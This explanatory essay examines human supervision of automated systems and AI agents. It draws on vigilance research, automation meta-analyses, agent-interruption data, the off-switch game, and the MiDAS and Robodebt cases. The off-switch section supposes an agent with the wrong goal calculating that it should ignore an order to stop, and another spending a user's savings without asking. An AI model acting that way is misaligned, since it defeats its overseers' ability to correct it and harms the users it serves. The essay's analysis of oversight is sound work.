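Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a bank installed software because it detects fraud better than analysts do, it is odd to expect an analyst to tell when its decisions are wrong.

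Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

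### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve results on ordinary days and make them worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which they describe in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Each experiment compared two or more degrees of automation. A higher degree meant automating later stages of the task, or more of the work within a stage.

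The meta-analysis used a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A score of +1 means the outcome rose consistently with the degree of automation, and −1 means it fell consistently.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Workload, as people rate it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |

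All four results were in the predicted direction, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. But of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved with automation. The method used only ranks, so it can't show how much worse people did after a breakdown. The analysis found no safe middle level at which people got the benefits of automation without the drawbacks.

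The trade-off was strongest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. At the bank, this would mean going from showing the analyst a fraud score to recommending a block. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This may be because people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

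If this is correct, requiring approval may do little to keep people in the loop, because software that recommends a block and waits for consent has already crossed the boundary. But the evidence is thin. The researchers found the pattern in a follow-up analysis, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what people did after a complete breakdown.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that most of the 18 experiments had students doing simple laboratory tasks. Only four used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. As automation increased in these four experiments, routine performance improved in one, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it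 found that increasing automation had no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports a study in which licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a power plant's control room. The operators' situation awareness increased with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

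Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the simulated plant failed while the automation that helped operators with their procedures kept working. More automation of that kind could easily help operators handle a valve fault. The study measured situation awareness by asking operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also had few crews, so it could have missed a real effect. When the operators rated how far out of the loop they were, their answers did fit the lumberjack effect.

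The reply is convincing about the nuclear study, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence on professionals. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the effect holds in complex workplaces. A bank therefore can't assume that its analysts would do as badly as the students, or that their experience would protect them.

### Pilots who keep or give up weapon release

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared approval with automatic action almost directly. Twelve pilots flew a simulator while monitoring a set of lights and gauges and dealing with targets on the ground. In both conditions, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon. In the first, the pilot had to release the weapon, much as at level 5. In the second, the computer released it, but the pilots still had to watch because they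 knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly.

Pilots who kept control of the release responded to abnormal lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average, compared with 3.81 when the computer fired by itself, but they followed the flight path less accurately. They reported no difference in workload. Hancock's explanation is that pilots have to keep their eyes near the target area when the computer can fire at any moment, but can look elsewhere when it needs their consent.

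Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The performance results alone only weakly support this, because each arrangement was better for one of the other two tasks. A better argument is that a pilot who controlled the release could have refused to fire when the computer selected the wrong weapon, which Hancock had it do once in each automated trial. Under full automation, the pilots' counts missed this mistake only once, but the weapon had already gone by the time they noticed.

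Real supervisors would probably notice fewer mistakes than the pilots did. The automated trials lasted only six minutes, a target appeared about once a minute, and the pilots knew that a question was coming. Nobody had to take over from a failed system, so the experiment doesn't test the lumberjack effect.

### Supervising a partly automated car

Many drivers now supervise automation every day. On the separate scale for cars, a level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload...* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared level 2 driving with manual driving. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

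| Outcome | Difference with partial automation |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | No significant difference (0.04) |
| Looking away from the road and other relevant areas | More (0.51) |
| Side tasks, all studies | More (0.28) |
| Side tasks, simulators only | More (0.76) |
| Side tasks, real roads only | No significant difference (0.11) |

Supervising the car therefore seems to take about as much mental effort as driving it, although people look at the road less. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel, perhaps to check on the automation, but also at other places away from the road. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some drivers get bored and look for something else to occupy them.

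The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is weaker. Most of the overall increase came from the only three groups of participants who drove in simulators. Some studies that found no effect on side tasks or workload also appear to have gone unpublished. On the other hand, Vasta and Biondi caution that an experimenter in the car may have affected how people behaved on real roads. This could have hidden an increase in side tasks, since few people will text while a researcher is watching.

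Experience may make supervision worse. In one study, drivers who were used to partial automation did more side tasks with it on than when driving manually, although participants as a whole showed no difference. In another, only experienced users found partial automation less demanding than manual driving. An experiment in which people try the system for an hour could therefore miss habits that develop over months.

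This evidence shows that instructions in a manual aren't enough to make people keep their eyes on the road. It doesn't show how many crashes partial automation causes or prevents, and the system may react well to hazards that a tired driver would miss.

### Are experienced users of AI agents better supervisors?

People also supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in the months before its automated check became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

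Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it opposes rules that would require people to approve every action. This conclusion is reasonable if people approve most dangerous commands anyway, as the testers in its later experiment did.

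But more interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. A user who no longer approves each action can stop one only by interrupting, so the interruption rate could rise even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who reach 750 sessions may have differed, even at the start, from those who stopped after ten.

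Data on when users interrupt an agent does not include the mistakes they missed, so it can't show what share of mistakes they catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had little to do with mistakes. For example, some users had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 turns in 1,000, for the same mix of reasons. About 29 of those interruptions would supply context or corrections. If the agent made 30 serious mistakes in those 1,000 turns, the users might be catching nearly all of them. If it made 300, they would be missing at least nine in ten.

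Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have been supervising less, or the agent may have needed less correction. So a rise or fall in interventions isn't enough to judge the quality of supervision. The February data shows that experienced users supervise differently, but it doesn't show whether they do it better.

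The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit is not a problem for most of this work. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people are likely to watch an agent closely for that long, though they may not need to if they can test the finished software before using it. Anthropic points out that such testing is unusually easy for software, and that people may be slower to give up approvals where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. Testing at the end also doesn't help if the agent has already deleted a live database.

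An agent that recognises when it is unsure can reduce the need for constant watching by asking for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent won't ask for help when it is confidently wrong, which is when a supervisor matters most.

### Loss of skill

An analyst who stops judging individual payments may eventually lose the ability to judge them, and doctors may have the same problem. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced AI to help detect growths in the bowel. It compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The share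 in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could explain some of the drop. It also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because it left out the colonoscopies in which AI was helping. The AI only pointed out possible growths, and the doctors decided what to do about them. If the AI did cause the decline, keeping a human in charge of every decision might not be enough to preserve that person's skill.

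Some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Bainbridge had expected both kinds of skill to decline. The result is a concern for fraud analysts, whose job is almost entirely thinking.

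Training can also fall behind the job. Lee and Seppelt describe a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators in which 75% of the questions tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary. The equipment also let operators track more ships, so they had to do more interpreting of what the ships were doing, but the exam tested too little of this. Practising an old skill is still worthwhile if a person may need it when the automation fails, which is why some pilots switch off the autopilot. At the bank, analysts could regularly judge a sample of payments without seeing the software's score. This would keep them in practice and show the bank whether they could still do the job.

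### Feeling in control

People who supervise automation may also feel less responsible for what happens. Psychologists call the feeling of causing something through one's own actions the sense of agency. They can measure it indirectly, because people tend to perceive the time between a deliberate action and its result as shorter than it is. This illusion usually weakens when people feel less in control.

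Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a simulated aircraft task with several levels of automation. As the autopilot took over more of the task, participants' sense of agency declined, according to both their own ratings and their time estimates.

Help from a machine can make people feel more in control. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency during continuous action*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) studied a task in which a person and a computer controlled movement together. Participants felt more in control as the computer helped more, until it was doing nearly everything. One likely reason is that the help brought the result closer to what they intended. Similarly, a driver may feel more skilled when the car corrects a clumsy turn.

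Seeing what an automated system is about to do can also make people feel more in control of it, as Le Goff, Rey and colleagues found in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018). Such a display may help a crew notice when the autopilot is about to make a wrong move. But people can feel more in control without gaining any power over the system. If the bank's software announced each block two seconds before placing it, the analyst might feel more in control but would rarely have time to stop a mistake.

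## When it is worth asking a human first

A bank can benefit from asking an analyst first even if the analyst misses many mistakes. The review is worthwhile if the mistakes the analyst catches would have cost more than the analyst's time and the good actions the analyst wrongly blocks.

Suppose a share *p* of the card blocks the software proposes are right. Compared with leaving the card alone, a right block gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*. If the software blocks cards automatically, each proposal is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average.

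Now suppose an analyst must approve each block. The analyst stops a share *s* of the wrong blocks, also stops a share *f* of the right ones, and costs *c* per case. Each proposal is then worth *p*(1 − *f*)*G* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)*L* − *c*. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the condition under which approval beats automatic action:

(1 − *p*)*sL* > *pfG* + *c*

The left side is the loss the analyst prevents, and the right side is the gain the analyst gives up plus the cost of the analyst's time.

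The table's figures are invented (*p* = 0.95, *G* = $200 and *c* = $3), except for the 13.6%, which is the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused.

| Analyst | Loss from a wrong block | Loss prevented per case | Gain thrown away | Analyst's time | Net effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% of wrong blocks and 2% of right ones | 400 | 16.00 | 3.80 | 3.00 | +9.20 |
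| Stops 13.6% of wrong blocks and no right ones | 400 | 2.72 | 0 | 3.00 | −0.28 |
| Stops 13.6% of wrong blocks and 2% of right ones | 4,000 | 27.20 | 3.80 | 3.00 | +20.40 |

Even an inattentive analyst is therefore worth asking if a mistake costs enough. In the last row, automatic blocking would lose the bank $10 per proposal, so the bank would do better to block no cards at all. Requiring the analyst's approval turns that loss into a gain of $10.40, even though the analyst still approves more than 86% of the wrong blocks. Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, even with its automated check.

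The case for asking a human first weakens as the software gets more accurate. With the careful analyst in the first row, requiring approval is no longer worthwhile once the software is right more than about 97.8% of the time.

The answer also depends on whose losses count. If a wrong block costs the customer $350 and the bank $50, a bank that counts only its own losses would conclude that even the careful analyst isn't worth paying, but it would keep the analyst if it also counted the customer's losses.

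### Delay, reversal and shared mistakes

A correct block loses value while it waits for approval, because the thief keeps spending. If the wait costs *d* for each correct block the analyst approves, the right side of the condition grows by *p*(1 − *f*)*d*. The careful analyst's $9.20 advantage disappears once *d* reaches about $9.90, which a thief can spend in seconds. The bank could avoid most of this cost by automatically holding only the suspicious payment while the analyst decides whether to block the card.

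Stopping for approval also slows down legitimate work. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people using the automated check ship about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how much approvals slow people down.

*L* should include only the harm that remains after someone corrects the mistake. If cardholders can lift a wrong block from their phones, *L* might fall from $400 to $40, and asking the careful analyst would then lose $5.20 per case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, with a rule that irreversible actions always warrant approval and reversible ones generally don't. It also recommends closer review of actions that are expensive, unfamiliar or likely to affect others.

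The rule that an agent should always ask a human before doing something irreversible is a reasonable starting point, but "always" is too strong. An agent can't unsend an email, but a shop that approved every routine delivery notice by hand would probably spend more on approvals than it saved. The guide also counts reading a file as reversible, which is wrong if the file contains a password.

An analyst who misses the same things as the software has a low *s*, even if they are accurate in general. This matters most when an automated check comes first. Suppose the bank's check removes 89% of the wrong blocks and the analyst then catches 5% of the rest, the same rates as for dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If neither removes any correct blocks, the analyst is worth $3 a case only when a wrong block costs more than about $10,000. Without the automated check, an analyst who caught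 13.6% of the wrong blocks would be worth $3 a case when a wrong block cost more than about $440.

### Do people improve on the system?

The condition needs realistic values for *s* and *f*. Experiments that compare people, AI and the two together give some idea of how *s* and *f* balance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

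When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (by 0.46 standard deviations over the people), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (by 0.54). People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, which is fairly close to a reviewer's job, although most of the experiments tested advice rather than consent to an action.

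Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design and the same accuracy of AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the machine's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more answers per 100 than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

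Most of that AI predates today's models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) analyzed 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, few of which were in the earlier set. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

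AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, with little human checking. The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task, which suggests giving the analyst a separate job, such as phoning the customer, instead of a second look at the same score. That finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

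If AI keeps improving, it will be better than people at more tasks, and human review will more often reduce average performance. But an average counts all mistakes equally unless someone weights them, so an experiment that measures only accuracy can make useful review look harmful. In the last row of the bank's table, the analyst stops about 7 wrong blocks and 19 right ones in every 1,000 proposals. This makes decisions less accurate but still saves $20.40 per case, because a wrong block costs 20 times as much as a missed block.

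### Acting, asking or doing nothing

A bank doesn't have to treat all of its software's proposals the same way, because some are more certain than others. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how a program can choose in each case between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example program, LookOut, scanned the email that a Microsoft Outlook user was reading and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

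Horvitz's method gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1.0 | 0 |
| Program asks | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Program does nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *q* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, acting is worth *q* on average, asking is worth 0.8*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), and doing nothing is worth 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*). Doing nothing is best when *q* is below 0.375, asking is best between 0.375 and about 0.78, and acting is best above that.

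These thresholds shift with the user's situation. An unwanted calendar bothers someone more when they are absorbed in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. It should act at a lower probability when the user is in a hurry and loses more if it fails to help. If questions are annoying enough, it may never be worth asking. For example, if the two values for asking fall to 0.6 and 0.5, the program should go directly from doing nothing to acting at a probability of about 0.59.

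The bank can use the same method. With the careful analyst and a $400 loss from a wrong block, asking is best when the probability of fraud is between about 30% and 98%. Below that range, leaving the card alone is better, and above it, automatic blocking is better. With an analyst who stops only 13.6% of wrong blocks and 2% of right ones, the range shrinks to between about 64% and 88%. These figures assume that the analyst does equally well at every score.

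It also depends on the software's probabilities being accurate. Suppose the software gives each payment in a group a 99% probability of fraud, but only 80% of them are fraudulent. It will block those cards without asking the careful analyst, although asking would have been better. So the bank needs to check the probabilities against how many payments turned out to be fraudulent.

Recent work applies these ideas to AI agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks some information and can either search for it or ask a person. The best policy depends only on how many searches have failed. When asking is only a small burden, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching while it waits. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how much the agent may interrupt and scores each question by how demanding and how justified it is.

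*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to include the downsides of interruption, mistaken actions and lost privacy, but treats permission as a separate requirement that no expected benefit can outweigh. Without this requirement, an agent could calculate that an investment was too promising to delay and spend its user's savings without asking.

### Why an unsure system gains by deferring

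A machine that calculates when to ask a human might also calculate that it should ignore an order to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

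Suppose a robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average (6 − 4), and switching off is worth 0. But if the person knows what is good for them, they will allow the action only when it helps, so waiting for their decision is worth 6. A robot that is 95% sure the action will help still gains slightly by waiting (9.5 against 9), and the advantage disappears only when the robot is certain.

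In general, if *U* is the action's value to the person, the value of waiting is the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. That can't be less than the average of *U*, or less than the zero the robot gets by switching off. The robot learns about *U* from the person's choice and loses nothing by waiting for it.

The case for waiting is weaker when the person makes mistakes. If they choose wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5 to the robot that is 60% sure, which is still better than acting. For the robot that is 95% sure, waiting is worth 8.5, less than the 9 it gets by acting. When the stakes are equal in both directions, waiting is better only if the person is wrong less often than the robot. The bank's condition gives the same result if *G* equals *L*, the analyst's time is free, and the analyst is as likely to misjudge a correct block as an incorrect one.

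Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as the action gets better, E[*π*′] is its average, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices depend closely on what is good for them. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child's judgment is poor.

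Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants defers more but accomplishes less, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to other beliefs and other kinds of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty.

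Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

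| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to guess which code it has. The user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it would average +2. Always asking therefore averages 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the user knows that a request means new code, and refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. This policy averages 1.75.

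Asking less often makes each request more informative. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models oversight with penalties for asking and for overseeing. In one of its examples, an agent that asks in every case does worse than one that asks only when it has a warning sign, partly because the person can't tell which requests to worry about.

In the file example, though, the assistant could tell the user which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it knows, the other can safely make the decision alone. A prompt that includes the relevant facts is better than either policy, because a user with full information would run only the compatible combinations, for an average of 2. Partial communication is less reliable, since it can make it optimal for the AI to defer less.

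These models assume that the agent has the right goal. If it doesn't, or if it underestimates its user, the same calculation could lead it to ignore a justified order to stop. So people have good reason to set the rules for when an agent must ask, even if the agent's own estimates are useful for deciding whether to ask in the remaining cases.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness when blood drains from the brain, and is then incapacitated for 28 seconds, according to research cited by Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025). An unconscious pilot can't approve a manoeuvre or respond to an alarm, and a conscious pilot may be concentrating too hard on a target to notice the ground. Scarpa (2015), in *Two Stories of Making a Difference in Aerospace Medicine with AsMA*, reports that US Air Force fighters had been flying into the ground at the same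 rate since 1969, despite many attempts to prevent these crashes with warnings.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard without waiting for the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, also since late 2014, presumably because the two counts ended on different dates.

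Both organisations helped develop the system, and neither compares it with a control group. But one of the pilots saved was a student who was unconscious in a jet heading for the ground, and he was unlikely to have recovered without help.

In terms of the bank's condition, delay here would lose nearly the whole gain. The probability of a right action is also unusually high, because the system acts only at the last moment. Scarpa explains that its designers made it intervene late enough to avoid nuisance recoveries. A warning has to come earlier to give the pilot time to react, when it is harder to tell whether the pilot is about to pull up anyway. An automatic system can therefore act on better evidence than one that must ask for approval.

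Even a veto can be dangerous when a system has to act within a fraction of a second. The team testing an automatic ground collision avoidance system first let pilots override it at any time, according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. In tests, a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft below its minimum safe altitude, and a delay of 0.3 seconds left it hundreds of feet lower. The system now in service still has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin.

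In 1999 the Air Force judged Auto GCAS not worth the cost. It funded the system only after accident data from 1992 to 2003 showed that flying into the ground was the leading cause of death among its fighter pilots.

Automated insulin delivery systems make much smaller decisions, but they make them day and night. People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin, and too much or too little is dangerous. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts an insulin pump. Asking for approval every five minutes would mean 288 requests a day, many of them while the person is asleep.

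Automated insulin delivery systems generally keep people in the target glucose range for more of the day than a sensor and pump without the automation. Users typically still have to enter their meals, which is sensible because the sensor can't detect what they are about to eat.

### When agencies removed the reviewer

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which compared what claimants had reported with information from their employers. When the two didn't match, the system could issue a finding of fraud without a human being involved. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency found fraud in more than 26,000 cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

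The agency stopped the automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

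Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a higher error rate of 93%, which people still often quote, but that figure came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

Human involvement may have helped, but we can't conclude that it halved the error rate, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. Perhaps the computer referred cases where the evidence of fraud was stronger or more complicated. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant had been paid correctly. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud.

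Investigators also worked with a faulty rule that spread a worker's wages evenly over a three-month quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefits could appear to have been working while claiming. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier progress report on the cases with staff involvement, shows that the agency had reviewed 14,454 findings and reversed 47.5% of them. The averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about 34 of every 100 findings reviewed. About 13 of every 100 were reversed for other reasons.

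The people in those cases had therefore done little to protect claimants from the rule. The agency reversed such findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to do so, so some of the claimants may have been working. But the agency still needed evidence to accuse them of fraud, and averaged wages could not provide it.

The other reversals show more clearly what a good reviewer could have done. In 15% of all the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something the agency hadn't known.

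The Australian government made a similar mistake on a larger scale with its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It divided a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, as Information Age describes.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while unemployed. Averaging her yearly income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as though she hid A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. The arithmetic is correct, but a yearly average doesn't show when she earned the money.

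By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. In total, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). A Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income (APRA, 2024).

Having an officer approve each Robodebt debt would have helped the woman only if the officer had her payslips and the authority to reject the calculation. An officer using the same averaged income would have approved her debt too, and it would have been just as unlawful. A fully automatic system that used her actual fortnightly earnings would not have created the debt. So the lawyer Raymond Sun, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, is only partly right to take the report's main message to be that there should have been a human in the loop.

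Removing review still made the faulty rule more harmful, because staff time no longer limited the number of cases it was applied to. A mistake in a shared rule affects everyone the rule applies to, while a careless officer's mistakes affect only the cases that officer handles. The bank's condition leaves this out because it covers only an approval's effect on its own case. A refusal to approve can also reveal that the rule is wrong, which protects people whose cases haven't been handled yet.

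Even a poor reviewer can be useful in this way. Suppose half the notices under a rule are wrong, and reviewers with access to payslips notice only 13.6% of the wrong ones. In a random sample of 100 notices, they would object about seven times on average, and the chance of no objections would be less than one in 1,000. If the agency sends 20,000 notices a week, stopping the scheme one week earlier would spare people 10,000 wrong ones. For this purpose, the agency could check a small sample before launch and regularly afterwards, without approving every case.

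Somebody also has to act on the objections. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

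## Who answers for the decision

Robodebt raised debts without an officer approving each one, but people chose the averaging rule and kept it after the criticism began. Whether they were responsible for a particular debt depends on which kind of responsibility is meant. Causal responsibility means having helped cause something. Moral responsibility means that others can fairly blame or praise a person for it, or expect an explanation. Legal responsibility is whatever the law imposes on a person for it, such as a duty to pay compensation or a criminal conviction.

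An analyst who wrongly blocks a card because a colleague forged the file has helped cause the mistake but isn't to blame for it. The bank may still have to compensate the customer, even if none of its staff did anything wrong, because some forms of legal liability require little more than having caused the harm. Criminal liability usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. A rule that made someone criminally responsible for a system they couldn't control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

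### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that for some actions of machines, nobody is responsible. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and know enough to foresee what it will do.
2. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that neither the manufacturer nor the operator chose or can fully inspect.
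3. As a result, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee or control some of the things these machines do.
4. Nobody else can either.
5. Therefore nobody can justly be held responsible for those things.

The first premise fits how people assign responsibility for harm from ordinary products. If you burn your house down while using a candle normally, you are responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Operating instructions, whether written or just understood, let users know what to expect and so give them control of the product.

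Learning machines have no complete instructions. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. The lift also had to make some mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Matthias doesn't think society can give up such machines, so morality and the law will have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

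Robodebt had no such responsibility gap. Its rule was fixed, and anyone who worked through one example could have predicted the false debts. Many automatic decisions are like this, so "the computer did it" is a poor excuse for them. A fraud model that retrains itself every night on the latest payments is closer to Matthias's case.

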